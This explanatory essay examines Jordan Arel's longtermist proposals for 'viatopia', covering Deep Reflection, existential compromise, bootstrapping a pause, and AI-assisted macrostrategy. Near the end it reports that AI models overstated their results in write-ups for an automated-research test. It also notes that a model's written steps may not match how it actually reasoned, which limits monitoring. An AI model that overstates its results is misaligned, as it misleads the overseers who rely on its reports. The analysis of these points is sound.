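# Jordan Arel's proposals for steering civilization toward viatopia

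## What viatopia is and why Arel wants to prepare for it before advanced AI

Viatopia is the philosopher William MacAskill's name for a society that is well placed to reach an extremely good future, even though nobody in it yet knows what that future looks like. The idea belongs to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks today. Most longtermists have worked on preventing human extinction. MacAskill and a few others ask how good the future will be if humanity survives, and whether people now can make it better.

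Jordan Arel, an independent researcher, has worked on that question since before he knew others were asking it. He wants people to design viatopian institutions before transformative AI arrives, meaning AI powerful enough to change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. He considers this urgent because of lock-in, a state in which nobody can realistically change a society's values, its institutions or who holds power. A group might cause lock-in deliberately by using AI to seize control, or lock-in might happen by accident, through a technology that nobody can recall once it has spread. Path-dependence is a milder version, in which early choices make some later outcomes much more likely and hard to reverse.

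### Arel's work and how people received it

Arel decided at around 13 to work on the long-term future. In 2021 he drafted a book about broad social strategies for avoiding catastrophe and reaching a good future. He considered calling it "Ways to Save the World" or "Paths to Utopia". In January 2022 he discovered effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and he moved to Berkeley to do research and community building. He publishes on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site.

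In 2024 Arel posted *Artificial Wisdom*, a series of four essays on AI systems that make people wiser. By wisdom he means, roughly, thinking that avoids large-scale errors. One of the essays, *Designing Artificial Wisdom*, is a plan for a research organization that gradually hands parts of its thinking to chains of AI prompts. It won a $500 runner-up prize in a contest with 90 entries. In AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, the judge Linh Chi Nguyen liked that Arel thought "from ground up", but found the scheme fairly vague and, at its level of abstraction, not very novel.

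His main project since March 2025 is "Deep Reflection", an essay that was 35,000 words long and still unfinished that October. He posted a summary in June under the title *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?* (2025). On 31 October 2025, he published the final versions of four essays for a competition attached to the collection *Essays on Longtermism*. The series is titled *Building Cooperative Viatopia*. In the first essay, Arel comments on two papers from the collection and argues that longtermists need practical infrastructure as well as theory. The second explains why he thinks viatopia is important, the third covers what AI labs, governments and the public could each do, and the fourth lists interventions. Two further essays, on a new kind of market and on raising children, go back to the 2021 draft, and the series page still lists them as unpublished.

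The essays drew little attention. According to *‘Essays on Longtermism’ Competition Winners*, there were 67 entries and three winners. Arel did not win, though MacAskill was one of the six judges. With so few prizes, not winning is weak evidence about the essays' quality. On the forum, the four essays got between five and ten points each and one comment in total, while the June summary got 19 points and one comment, from the forum's summarizing bot. Hardly anyone has argued with Arel in public, so objections to his proposals have to come from related debates or from working through his arguments directly.

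Arel says in a note at the head of the essays that the series was his first experiment with using Claude 4.5 Sonnet as a ghostwriter. He wrote the original in three days and then edited it heavily. He says most of the ideas are his own, but the model sometimes distorted them in ways that sounded logical, and it tended to call things "the best" or "the most important" without comparing them to anything. He apologizes for any remaining errors. The exception is the third essay, *Viatopia and Buy-In* (2025), which he describes as an excerpt from his own unfinished work. It seems fair to discount the superlatives in the other essays and to give more weight to claims that also appear in the June summary.

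### MacAskill's waystation

MacAskill introduced viatopia in his *Better Futures* series as "a state of the world where society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes". In January 2026, Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published his essay *Viatopia*, which defines it as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". The newer definition is more demanding, because a society that could guide itself well but never did would meet only the first.

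"Viatopia" means "by way of this place". The term expresses the idea that people can often recognize a good waystation without knowing their destination. MacAskill's examples are a teenager with no career plan, who still benefits from getting an education, and lost hikers, who should climb to where they can see their surroundings.

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two older ideas. Utopianism means working out the ideal end-state and aiming for it. Since Plato's *Republic*, people have designed perfect societies that their descendants found repellent, and MacAskill sees no reason why the present generation would do better. Protopianism, the futurist Kevin Kelly's term, means fixing the most urgent problems one at a time with no larger picture in mind. Karl Popper had defended much the same approach as "piecemeal engineering". MacAskill has more sympathy for this, but thinks it fails when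 many enormous problems arrive together and somebody has to rank them. For example, a society may have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow down and invest in wisdom and coordination. Someone with no view of where society should be heading has little basis for choosing, and may favor the short-term benefit.

For the content of viatopia MacAskill borrows from John Rawls, who used "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want. The societal equivalents would be useful to a society whatever future its members hope for: material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and to gain from trade, very low catastrophic risk. To these he adds conditions that help a society steer:

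- a wide variety of futures stays possible;
- people have both the ability and the motivation to reflect on their values;
- collective deliberation works in such a way that better arguments win over time;
- decision-making helps people realize what they value as fully as possible;
- the whole arrangement is stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it.

MacAskill calls the list provisional. A piecemeal reformer would accept most of the primary goods, so viatopia differs from protopia mainly in the steering conditions, and in cases like the one about AI and disease, where a quick gain competes with those conditions. The last condition is also in some tension with the first, since an arrangement that nobody can overturn is itself a kind of lock-in. The solution is presumably to fix the procedure and leave the results open. Arel says something close to this in the June summary, where he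 wants to lock in a process for working out values without committing to particular ones.

Arel's and MacAskill's ideas are easy to confuse, partly because the two reached similar conclusions. Arel was writing about "Paths to Utopia" in 2021, and in 2025 he used "seed reflection" for an intermediate arrangement that leads society toward deeper reflection. He now treats viatopia as the main example of seed reflection. The word viatopia and the list above are MacAskill's. Arel came up with the term "Deep Reflection" and with the "instrumental commoditization thesis", which is his main argument for starting early. His "diversity mechanism" is to have many good designs ready so that leaders feel they must compare them. He also uses his term "existential compromise" for dividing the very large resources of the future so that people with different values each get most of what they want.

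### From viatopia to Deep Reflection

Arel values viatopia as a means rather than the goal, because it could lead to Deep Reflection, which means examining all crucial considerations to find a strategy for the best achievable future, and then acting on the result. A crucial consideration, a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is any factor that could materially change the value of the future and that people must understand to act well. The moral status of digital minds might be one. Arel thinks there are at least dozens, and that mistakes about them multiply, so he wants people to study them together. This kind of research, on which large-scale choices most affect humanity's long-term future, is called macrostrategy.

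In June 2025 Arel still called the whole idea Optimal Reflection, and he named three existing proposals as candidates for it:

- The Long Reflection, from MacAskill and Toby Ord, is a period of perhaps centuries or even millions of years in which humanity, already safe from catastrophe, puts off irrevocable decisions while it works out what it values.
- Coherent extrapolated volition, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a method by which a powerful AI would predict what humanity would collectively want if people knew more and thought faster, and would act on that.
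- Good Reflective Governance, from the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, relies on institutions that keep re-examining their own goals, methods and results, and correct themselves over long stretches of time.

MacAskill and Arel use the term "Long Reflection" differently, though the difference matters little. MacAskill now describes it as one form viatopia could take, while Arel includes it among the processes that a viatopia would grow into.

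No government is likely to pause for a thousand years of moral philosophy, so Arel wants the intermediate step. As he describes it in the June summary, advanced AI first produces enough wealth to leave people "far beyond satisfied". Security measures block the most dangerous paths. Society slows the unpredictable uses of AI and speeds up others, such as health, education and better government. Different societies try different arrangements, people move freely among them, and the arrangements that most improve knowledge and moral judgment spread. Through these changes, humanity drifts into reflecting seriously on what to do next.

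The weak point is Arel's claim that such a world would "naturally converge" on reflection. He offers no evidence for it in the summary, and people who already have everything they want might just as easily lose interest in hard questions about what is worth wanting. That is also a guess, but a viatopia in his sense has to produce reflection reliably, so a pleasant society that merely permits it would not qualify.

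### The instrumental commoditization thesis

Arel wants to prepare before advanced AI exists, although people could in principle wait and ask it for institutional designs. His main reason is what he calls the instrumental commoditization thesis, which he sets out in *Building Cooperative Viatopia*.

Arel's argument has three steps. First, as AI improves, plans become easy to carry out, until anyone who can specify an institution or a technology clearly enough can have it. Second, good specifications are then scarce, and the main question becomes what exactly people should do. Third, leaders with new powers and little time will not search through every possibility; they will adopt whatever worked-out proposal is already available. Arel concludes that some of the most valuable work before transformative AI is to settle on good goals and finish several designs.

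The first step can be partly tested, because AI has already made one kind of execution, writing code, much easier. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where much of the world's software is written. They compared each developer who took up an AI coding tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Tools that complete code as the developer types raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by about 40%. Agents that write code alongside the developer brought the cumulative gain to about 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. Yet the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases, the finished versions users can install, by 30%.

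Their explanation is that each stage of production needs human effort as well as the output of the stage before, and that the one is a poor substitute for the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, on a scale where zero means that the two cannot replace each other at all. A simplified version shows what such a number implies. Let A be the AI's output, H the human effort at the next stage, and give them equal weight:

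Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

When A and H are both 1, Y is also 1. As A grows without limit, the first term vanishes and Y approaches about 1.26. Infinite code, with the same people reviewing it, therefore increases that stage's output by about 26%.

The constraint did move, as Arel predicts, but it moved to reviewing, testing and launching, which are still parts of carrying out a plan, rather than to the choice of goals. Most institutions have more such stages than software has, so human checking will probably delay a new constitution for longer than it delays an app. A new voting system, for example, needs drafting, legal review, a legislature's approval, trained staff, and voters who trust it.

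One result in the study does give Arel some support. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found that more new apps were released, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. This suggests that developers can now make more apps than people want, and that knowing what is worth making is in short supply. The evidence is not conclusive, though, because the extra apps might be poor or users might be slow to find them.

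These figures count against the pace Arel predicts. Arel writes that AI will "very soon" make it possible to implement nearly any design that people can specify clearly, but in software, the field where generative AI has gone furthest, a near-tripling of commits has so far led to less than a third more releases. The figures cover tools from 2022 to 2026, so they don't refute a claim about future AI, and Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, reports that the researchers expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks.

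The third step faces a different objection, which nobody seems to have raised with Arel. If AI makes plans easy to carry out, it should also make them easy to design. A leader who wanted twenty constitutions could have them by the afternoon, so proposals written in 2025 would be of little use. Arel partly concedes this, since he expects advanced AI to produce better strategy than humans can. But he argues that early work determines who is well positioned when advanced AI arrives, and that people under pressure use what is available.

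The software study suggests a better answer. Drafting has become fast, but checking is still slow. A design that people have already debated, tried on a small scale and come to trust has been through that slow process, which no model can quickly replace. Arel asks for "vetted" proposals, and on this reading most of their value comes from the vetting. The slowness of checking therefore strengthens his third step, although it weakens his first. It would also favour running pilot projects over writing more proposals, at least once a few decent ones exist.

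### Is this work worth more than AI safety?

Even if preparation helps, the people who might do it could instead work on AI safety, which tries to keep advanced AI from causing extinction or taking control. Arel compared the two in the June summary using a preliminary model, in which an extra unit of work on reflection was plausibly five times as valuable as an extra unit on AI safety. He wrote that the draft was for review only and that he did not endorse any of the conclusions. He offered reviewers the documents containing the full model.

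He did publish the break-even point. Work on the two causes is equally valuable, he says, if humanity has a 44% chance of becoming secure from extinction and a 33% chance of successful reflection, if success makes the future ten times as good, and if progress is equally easy in both. A very simple formula reproduces these numbers. It is a reconstruction, and Arel's own model has more parts. Let p be the chance of survival, q the chance of successful reflection given survival, and k the factor by which reflection improves the future. Extinction counts as zero and survival without reflection as one. The expected value is then

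V = p × (1 + (k − 1) × q)

A small increase in p is worth 1 + (k − 1)q, and the same increase in q is worth (k − 1)p. With k = 10, p = 4/9 and q = 1/3, both equal 4. The formula also explains a result Arel calls counterintuitive. Even if reflection made the future infinitely better, work on reflection would be worth only a third more than safety work at these values of p and q. Humanity has to survive to reflect, so every gain from reflection also makes survival more valuable.

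Rearranging the formula shows that reflection beats safety work only when p exceeds q by more than 1/(k − 1). The gap must exceed about 11 percentage points for a tenfold improvement, 50 for a threefold improvement, and 100 for a doubling, which is impossible. The result therefore depends heavily on whether reflection makes the future two or ten times better, but very little on whether it makes it ten times or infinitely better. Arel defends the large factor by saying that crucial considerations multiply. Someone who rejects that premise should expect safety work to beat reflection, as long as progress is equally easy in both fields.

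Arel thinks progress is easier in reflection than in AI safety, and this decides his estimate. He guesses, "very roughly," that 1,200 people work on AI safety and 100 or fewer on reflection, so the newer field should have far more easy gains left. Suppose that doubling the workforce adds the same number of percentage points in either field, a common rule of thumb for diminishing returns. One more person then adds twelve times as much to reflection as to safety. Suppose also that the chance of survival is 80%, the chance of successful reflection is 10%, and successful reflection makes the future only one and a half times as good. If one more person added the same number of percentage points in either field, safety work would be worth about 2.6 times as much as reflection. With the twelvefold difference, reflection is worth about four and a half times as much as safety work.

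An answer close to Arel's five can therefore come almost entirely from the headcount. But a field can be small because it is hard, and nobody has shown that the first hundred people made progress. Arel says that the biggest challenge may be winning over decision-makers, and that AI safety already has concrete proposals for policymakers while reflection has few. He suggests setting up at least one organization devoted to the subject to see whether it makes progress.

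## Keeping options open and winning agreement

In Arel's view, people have to be persuaded to reflect before they make large changes that are hard to reverse, and then persuaded to act on the conclusions. He thinks viatopia would help with both, because most people would enjoy living in it and would grow wiser there. But the agreement to reflect has to come early, probably just as advanced AI gives a few leaders great power and little time to think. MacAskill and Arel have each described a way to slow those leaders down.

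### Extending a short delay

MacAskill calls his method bootstrapping. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* starts with a danger he calls lock-in escape velocity. Suppose the leaders of a world government can keep themselves in power for ten years. During that time they find ways to make another twenty years very likely, then another forty, and so on. Their short hold on power becomes permanent, though nobody planned it.

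Reflection might grow in the same way. MacAskill imagines that the country leading in AI pauses frontier development for a month, which it could plausibly do alone without losing its lead. Its leaders then see that they need longer, so they add another month, then several. His other example is a global constitutional convention, where delegates from every country get one month to settle questions such as who owns resources in space and what rights AIs have. If a month is too short, they can adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate. Nobody has to decide in advance how long the process will last, and it might take months or thousands of years.

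The comparison with entrenched rulers is weaker than it looks, because rulers can use power to get more power, whereas a month of reflection doesn't make anyone want a second month. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *Bootstrapping to viatopia* made a similar point, that the delegates' motives may change along the way and that it is unclear why deliberation should speed up at all. In Arel's retelling, the delegates extend the convention because their research keeps turning up crucial considerations they had missed, and each discovery gives them a reason to look further. That reasoning works for delegates who want the right answer, but a delegate who already likes the current draft has a reason to stop before anyone finds a problem with it.

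The same reader noticed that a series of temporary constitutions, each lasting longer than the one before, could also fairly be called gradual lock-in. MacAskill gives a partial answer in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, where he compares viatopia to the US Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process and left room for experiments. But the example also supports the reader's concern, because three-quarters of the states must agree to amend that constitution.

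Another reader argued that people who want rapid AI progress may see a one-month pause as a slippery slope to an indefinite one. MacAskill has said openly that he hopes it will grow. The reader did not recommend hiding this hope, but it makes a pause intended for bootstrapping harder to agree on than an ordinary one-month pause, and ease of agreement was the main attraction of a single month.

### A long menu of designs

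Arel's diversity mechanism gives leaders a reason to pause. If only one or two viatopia designs are ready when transformative AI arrives, leaders may simply carry one out, but he thinks having dozens, each attractive in a different way, will make the need to compare them obvious. The comparison then turns up new considerations, which start the bootstrapping process. His proposed Good World Project would be one source of these designs.

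There is some tension here with Arel's argument for starting early, which assumes that hurried leaders grab whatever worked-out plan is at hand. A leader who does that with one plan on the table may do the same with forty. A simple model suggests how far a longer menu helps. Suppose that a leader cannot tell beforehand how good any design is, and that each is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 by the leader's own standards. Studying n designs and taking the best gives n/(n + 1) on average. If each study costs c, the net result is

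n/(n + 1) − cn

This is highest when n + 1 = 1/√c. If c, the loss from studying each design, is 0.01, the leader should study nine and ignore the rest, so having forty designs available causes no more delay than having nine. If a race with a rival makes that loss four times as large, the number falls to four. Arel is probably right that several designs are better than one, but the first few provide nearly all the benefit.

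The model also assumes that the leader is unsure. A ruler with firm preferences and a decisive lead will look for a design that suits them, and a longer menu of designs makes it more likely that they find one. Where several governments must all agree and each favours a different design, they have to bargain before anyone can go ahead, though the delay might be deadlock rather than reflection. The mechanism therefore depends on power already being spread out, which a menu of designs does not bring about.

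### Several viatopias at once

Leaders might not have to choose one design. Arel suggests a "metatopia", in which several viatopias run in parallel, in different places or in simulation, and learn from one another. People would choose which one to live in. He compares this to the blogger Scott Alexander's "Atomic Communitarianism" and to a similar option from the writer Holden Karnofsky.

Metatopia is partly a response to what Arel considers one of the most basic design problems, which is that human agency and the value of the future often trade off against each other. People sometimes take a path that makes the alternatives increasingly hard to reach, even though they would have preferred one of those alternatives had they tried it. Stopping them would restrict their present choice to protect later ones. If many societies exist side by side, one community's mistake at least leaves the other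 paths open, and its members can see how neighbouring societies are doing.

The same trade-off then arises between societies. Arel says the viatopias need overall coordination so that none destroys another, and whoever provides it will have power over all of them. People can experiment with the rules inside each society, but there is only one set of rules between societies, and that set has to work the first time. Free movement is also difficult, because children don't choose where they are born and a community that wants to last has good reason to teach them not to leave.

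### Dividing a very large future

Arel's main hope for agreement is existential compromise, an idea he took from work on digital minds. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss "super-beneficiaries", beings that could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being, would find the split about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. For ordinary humans, it might be more than 90% as good as having everything. Arel cites the same figures from Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023).

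The 99.99% follows from arithmetic, because a total utilitarian's score rises in proportion to resources. The 90% is a judgment that depends on how quickly people's wants run out. Arel writes that the future could hold 10⁵² human lives or more, and 0.01% of that is 10⁴⁸. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of resources, so that each tenfold increase adds one point, starting from zero at a single lifetime's worth, then 10⁴⁸ scores 48 and 10⁵² scores 52. The smaller share is therefore about 92% as good as the whole. Divided among eight billion people, it gives each of them more than 10³⁸ lifetimes' worth of resources.

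Bostrom and Shulman also suggest some minimum shares, which they think become harder to defend as they get larger. Everyone should have at least a fantastically good life. Perhaps everyone should have a quadrillionth of the accessible universe, which for eight billion people adds up to 0.0008%, well within the 0.01%. Perhaps present-day humanity should control 10%, which would take a tenth of the future from the utilitarian.

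In Arel's version, the two sides are mostly people with different values. Those who want modest, human-scale societies get a permanent guarantee of them, and everyone else can use what remains once reflection is complete. Arel says he might prefer to live in a modest utopia himself, "at least for a while".

For someone who values resources in strict proportion to their amount, a 0.01% share is only 0.01% as good as having everything. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill expect little gain from trade between two views that each want as much as possible of different things, unless some hybrid satisfies both, such as beings who are both very blissful and very wise. Similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. For example, two people who care about worship but follow different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

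People who care about status pose a separate problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival. If each wants more than the other, no amount of resources can satisfy both. Arel lists the human taste for zero-sum contests among his obstacles, but his main way of satisfying people is abundance, which can't resolve such contests.

The compromise also depends on people caring mainly about their own share, but many moral views concern what happens everywhere. An opponent of slavery would not accept it in a distant galaxy in return for a larger share. People who care about others' suffering can also be extorted, because someone can demand resources from them by threatening to cause suffering. On views that weigh bad things more heavily than good ones, carrying out even a small number of such threats could cancel most of the value of the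 future. Shulman and Bostrom therefore want any consensus policy to limit the means of producing extreme misery, even if this leaves humans somewhat worse off.

Arel wants abundance to come before the large decisions. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, however, that someone who is poor today might settle for comfort and security, but once very rich may want each additional galaxy as much as the last. If so, people should agree on how to divide resources before they get rich, even if they decide later how to use them.

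### The ban on leaving the solar system

To keep the resources undivided, Arel would strictly prohibit anyone from leaving the solar system, "or perhaps galaxy", until Deep Reflection is complete. He does not say who would enforce this.

The two versions differ greatly in difficulty. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a ruling from Earth could take tens of thousands of years to reach a settler near the edge. Enforcement would have to travel with the settlers, who would by then control billions of star systems. A ban at the edge of the solar system is more realistic, but a single launch could defeat it, because nobody can overtake a probe already moving at close to the speed of light. Somebody would need to watch every launch site and be able to stop any launch. People worried about lock-in should fear an authority with that power and no rival.

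Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes a more developed scheme in which every probe leaving the solar system must carry a superintelligent AI that enforces a few universal rules, including respect for property and a prohibition on astronomical suffering. This might also mean delaying launches until people have thought carefully about the rules, but launches could begin once a reliable enforcer existed. Arel's ban might never end, since he says elsewhere that continuous reflection may be preferable to a single grand process, and continuous reflection is never complete.

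A ban on expanding beyond the solar system would also do nothing to stop a race for the resources within it. Bostrom and Shulman note that most of the solar system's resources are in space rather than on Earth, and that a society with access to them could soon dwarf the others and then easily coerce them.

### What Arel asks of labs, governments and the public

Arel thinks the AI labs may be the most sympathetic of the three groups. He would like them to show policymakers early previews of both frightening and beneficial systems, explain viatopia to the public, work together on its applications, and build the most useful ones before there is a market for them.

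Arel's evidence is mainly what the AI companies' leaders have said. He lists heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories of the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, which call for safe and widely shared AI, and he cites the companies' founding missions. He admits that some of this may be "safety washing". He mistakenly gives the "windfall clause", a promise by firms to share extreme profits, as an example of OpenAI's public spirit, but researchers at Oxford proposed it. He also writes that OpenAI had "attempted" to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, when it had completed the change three days before he published, with its nonprofit keeping control.

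A lab's conduct is better evidence than its mission statement, and Anthropic's conduct is mixed. Arel (2026), in *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, praises the company for strictly limiting its Fable 5 model to its own disadvantage. He also reports that it made the model worse at machine-learning work to keep competitors from using it to speed up their research, and later switched to less controversial methods. If the lab he trusts most guards its lead like this, partnerships between labs will be hard to arrange.

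Arel wants governments to create incentives for beneficial applications that the market won't pay for, and to agree on treaties governing the use of AI. Others have proposed a Manhattan Project or a CERN for AI. He would prefer a "Bell Labs", perhaps an international one, named after the American telephone company's research arm, where the transistor was invented. He doesn't develop the idea. A regulated monopoly funded the original, so a new one would need a similarly patient funder.

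He also hopes AI will search through enormous numbers of possible treaties for one that every party can accept. Bostrom and Shulman think AI will clearly help enforce agreements, through "treaty bots" that both sides have inspected, but are less sure it will help people reach them. Negotiations sometimes fail because each side hopes to gain by threatening to walk away, rather than because an acceptable treaty is hard to find.

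Arel argues against leaving things to existing democratic institutions because they are not built to "foom" well, meaning to cope when AI suddenly accelerates parts of the system. Profit-seeking, addictive apps, weapons research and the pursuit of power might speed up faster than the checks on them. He accepts that most or even all of the present system may survive with additions. That makes his proposal less radical than it sounds, and he concludes that it "shouldn't be too hard" to make it politically feasible.

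The American government's actions have not supported this so far. On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Arel wants to slow dangerous uses while speeding up good ones, which would take fairly strong regulation.

Arel asks supporters among the public to demand viatopian policies, start companies, run for office and vote accordingly. He says there is no need to mention "weird sci-fi possibilities and the deep future" to everyone else, and he expects people whose needs are met to turn to higher things by themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill have some evidence against this. They estimate that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth but give away about $50 billion, or 6% of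 that. Also, voters who are promised a better life but not told about a ban on leaving the solar system have not consented to the ban.

### The obstacles Arel lists

Arel names twelve obstacles, from impatience to public disapproval. Perhaps the deepest is what he calls the chicken-and-egg problem. People cannot measure or reward moral progress unless they already know which direction it lies in. He also worries that a group, or even a global majority, might lock in mediocre values because it prefers stability. And he wants a mechanism that is "virtually indestructible" yet contains no serious mistakes, which would be very hard to achieve on a first attempt.

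Another is reproduction. If values that favour having many descendants spread faster than good ones, moral progress will be difficult over many generations. Digital minds would make this much more urgent because they can copy themselves easily, so the process could take far less time than Arel seems to have in mind.

Arel thinks these problems can probably be solved because advanced AI can help. It could help design a mechanism or forecast its failures. The chicken-and-egg problem is harder, since people would need to decide whose values an AI adviser should start from and whether to follow advice they dislike. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that politicians today mostly choose advisers who share their worldview.

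### Arel's doubts about governments and treaties

Two of Arel's posts from 2026 are relevant to his support for government action. The first followed a US directive of 12 June that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* records Anthropic's statement that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Arel argued that the order slowed the most safety-focused lab because of a weakness that rival models shared. The technique at issue amounted to asking the model to fix some code, which reveals flaws so that people can repair them. The case shows how hard it is to separate dangerous uses of AI from beneficial ones, which Arel's plan requires.

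He labelled the post "low-confidence shower thoughts", but his complaint that companies had no clear rules has some support. According to the Harvard Law Review, the Commerce Department relied partly on a provision about military-intelligence uses by specified countries, yet it restricted all foreign nationals and did not explain which of those uses the models made possible.

On 29 August Arel discussed treaties, particularly Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes it as a deal between the United States and China to pause software progress just before AI begins to improve itself explosively. Arel fears that such a deal might leave China free to do what it likes with a fraction of the universe, perhaps in proportion to its population. A dictator could then hold arbitrary power over as many as 10⁵² people. If that figure is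 the total for the whole future, China's share would be nearer 2 × 10⁵¹, but the worry would be much the same. Arel writes that the arrangement seems "profoundly sketchy" even if those people had lives worth living.

He does not withdraw his 2025 support for international governance in either post. In June he objected to a badly aimed intervention, and in August he asked for plans that avoid permanent dictatorship without being more catastrophic in other ways. But the August post undermines existential compromise as he first described it, because guaranteeing a share to every set of values includes guaranteeing one to autocrats, and better enforcement would make their rule more permanent. A dictator who received even the 0.01% that looked generous for ordinary humans would rule 10⁴⁸ lives. The obvious fix is to attach conditions to every share, such as a right to leave and a ban on cruelty,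 but an autocrat would have little reason to agree to them.

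## Using AI for strategy research and human judgment

People would have to get many things right besides the conditions attached to each share of the future. Arel estimates that there are dozens to over a hundred crucial considerations, from moral questions to the order in which technologies arrive. Mistakes about them multiply, so two that each halve the value of the future leave only a quarter of it, however well everything else goes. He wants AI to help people study these questions and other AI tools to make people wise enough to judge the answers.

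### How errors multiply

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the future depends on 100 independent factors, and that humanity has a 10% chance of making an error on each one that halves the future's value. Each factor then multiplies the expected value by 0.95, and all of them together leave

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or 0.6% of the maximum. Getting one factor completely right raises this by only about a twentieth. Halving every error rate gives 0.975¹⁰⁰, or 8%, which is about thirteen times as much. Arel adds that the factors affect one another in ways that nobody can foresee, so success on one may do damage elsewhere. Philosophers call this complex cluelessness.

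The assumption of independence matters a lot, though. Suppose instead that a society is careful or careless about everything, with an even chance that its error rates are all 5% or all 15%. The average error rate is still 10%, but the expected value is now 4% of the maximum, and nearly all of it comes from the careful case. Whether people reason well in general then matters more than getting any single question right.

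Carl Shulman objected to Arel's framework in a comment on MacAskill's series. Shulman has since retracted the comment, and Arel isn't sure his own summary of it is fair. As Arel understands the objection, if value really depends on so many factors, humanity will almost certainly lose most of that value anyway, so people should concentrate on worlds where a few broad conditions are enough, such as preventing autocracy. MacAskill replied that there may be only a small number of factors, which would make targeted work more promising.

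Shulman's argument works even if such worlds are unlikely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that only five factors matter and a 90% chance that all 100 do. On a scale where 1 is the best possible future, the five-factor worlds are worth 0.95⁵, or 0.77, on average, and they hold about 94% of the total expected value. Even so, those five factors aren't necessarily the best thing to work on. Removing all error on them adds about 0.024 to expected value, while halving the error rate on all 100 factors adds about 0.077, mostly by improving the 100-factor worlds.

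The dispute therefore depends on how much research can reduce errors across the board. In this example, research has to cut every error rate by about 28% to match the targeted work. A 10% cut would add only 0.006. Arel replies to Shulman that AI can make the large reduction possible. He also expects people to find at least a few good proxies for progress without AI.

In January 2026 Arel moved somewhat closer to Shulman's position. His post *If we get primary cruxes right, secondary cruxes will be solved automatically* divides crucial considerations, which he now also calls cruxes, into primary and secondary ones. If people get the primary cruxes right, they will later get the secondary ones right too, even if they ignore them for now. At the highest level, Arel sees preventing existential catastrophe and achieving Deep Reflection as the only two primary cruxes. This shortens the list less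 than it seems to, because Deep Reflection by definition includes working out everything else. One level down, Arel admits, things get "mushy" because several sets of primary cruxes might each be enough. For example, slowing AI down might prevent catastrophe, but so might using AI to supervise slightly stronger AI. A commenter doubted that the two labels made the problem any easier and asked for an example.

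### Automated macrostrategy

Arel calls using AI on these questions automated macrostrategy, an idea that grew out of his 2024 work on artificial wisdom. The basic unit in *Designing Artificial Wisdom* is a workflow, which divides a hard question into steps and passes the output of one AI prompt to the next. On the question of when to settle space, for instance, one prompt might list considerations, another look for evidence on each, and another search the draft for known biases. Arel calls such checks "error-correcting codes" in natural language. Other workflows choose and combine the existing ones, and researchers measure which work best.

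Arel would run large numbers of Monte Carlo simulations to study how the factors interact. Researchers give each uncertain quantity a range, a computer draws values at random from those ranges thousands of times, and the spread of results shows which quantities matter most. This is useful when people have some idea of the ranges. But nobody has much idea of the right range for the moral weight of a digital mind, and running more simulations doesn't correct a bad guess.

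Arel wants the system to improve automatically as AI models improve. He suggests a hierarchy of instructions, with a single command at the top to find the best strategy. Lower levels break that command into specific moral and factual questions, with data, examples and carefully framed projects. Weaker models would need the detailed levels, while stronger ones could start higher up. Arel cites the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods using more computing power tend to beat methods people build by hand.

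A library of handwritten prompts is rather close to what that lesson warns against. Arel's 2024 essay cites Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, on how much even simple workflows helped GPT-3.5. AI companies have since trained their models to divide problems into steps without such help. Arel partly anticipates this, because he wants systems that eventually design their own workflows. Good questions and ways of checking their answers would probably stay useful longer than the prompts.

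The work would also need computing power and early access to the best models. MacAskill, whom Arel cites in support, expects AI companies to use their first very capable systems mainly to improve AI rather than to think about grand strategy. Donors could pay for the computing power. Early access is harder to get because only the companies can grant it, and they would be giving up capacity they want for themselves.

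Arel considers workflows safer than making models wiser through more training, because people can read the intermediate steps. But what a model writes may not match how it reached its answer, and as the models inside a workflow get stronger, more of the thinking happens within a single step, where nobody can read it. The *Artificial Wisdom* series also argues that because people could keep an AI under control and still use it very unwisely, artificial wisdom helps in any scenario unless work on it causes alignment to fail.

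### Can AI do this kind of research?

Arel doesn't claim that current AI can reliably automate research, and the tests so far support his caution. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique that worked as well as a recently published human one they had never seen. The human technique teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated their results.

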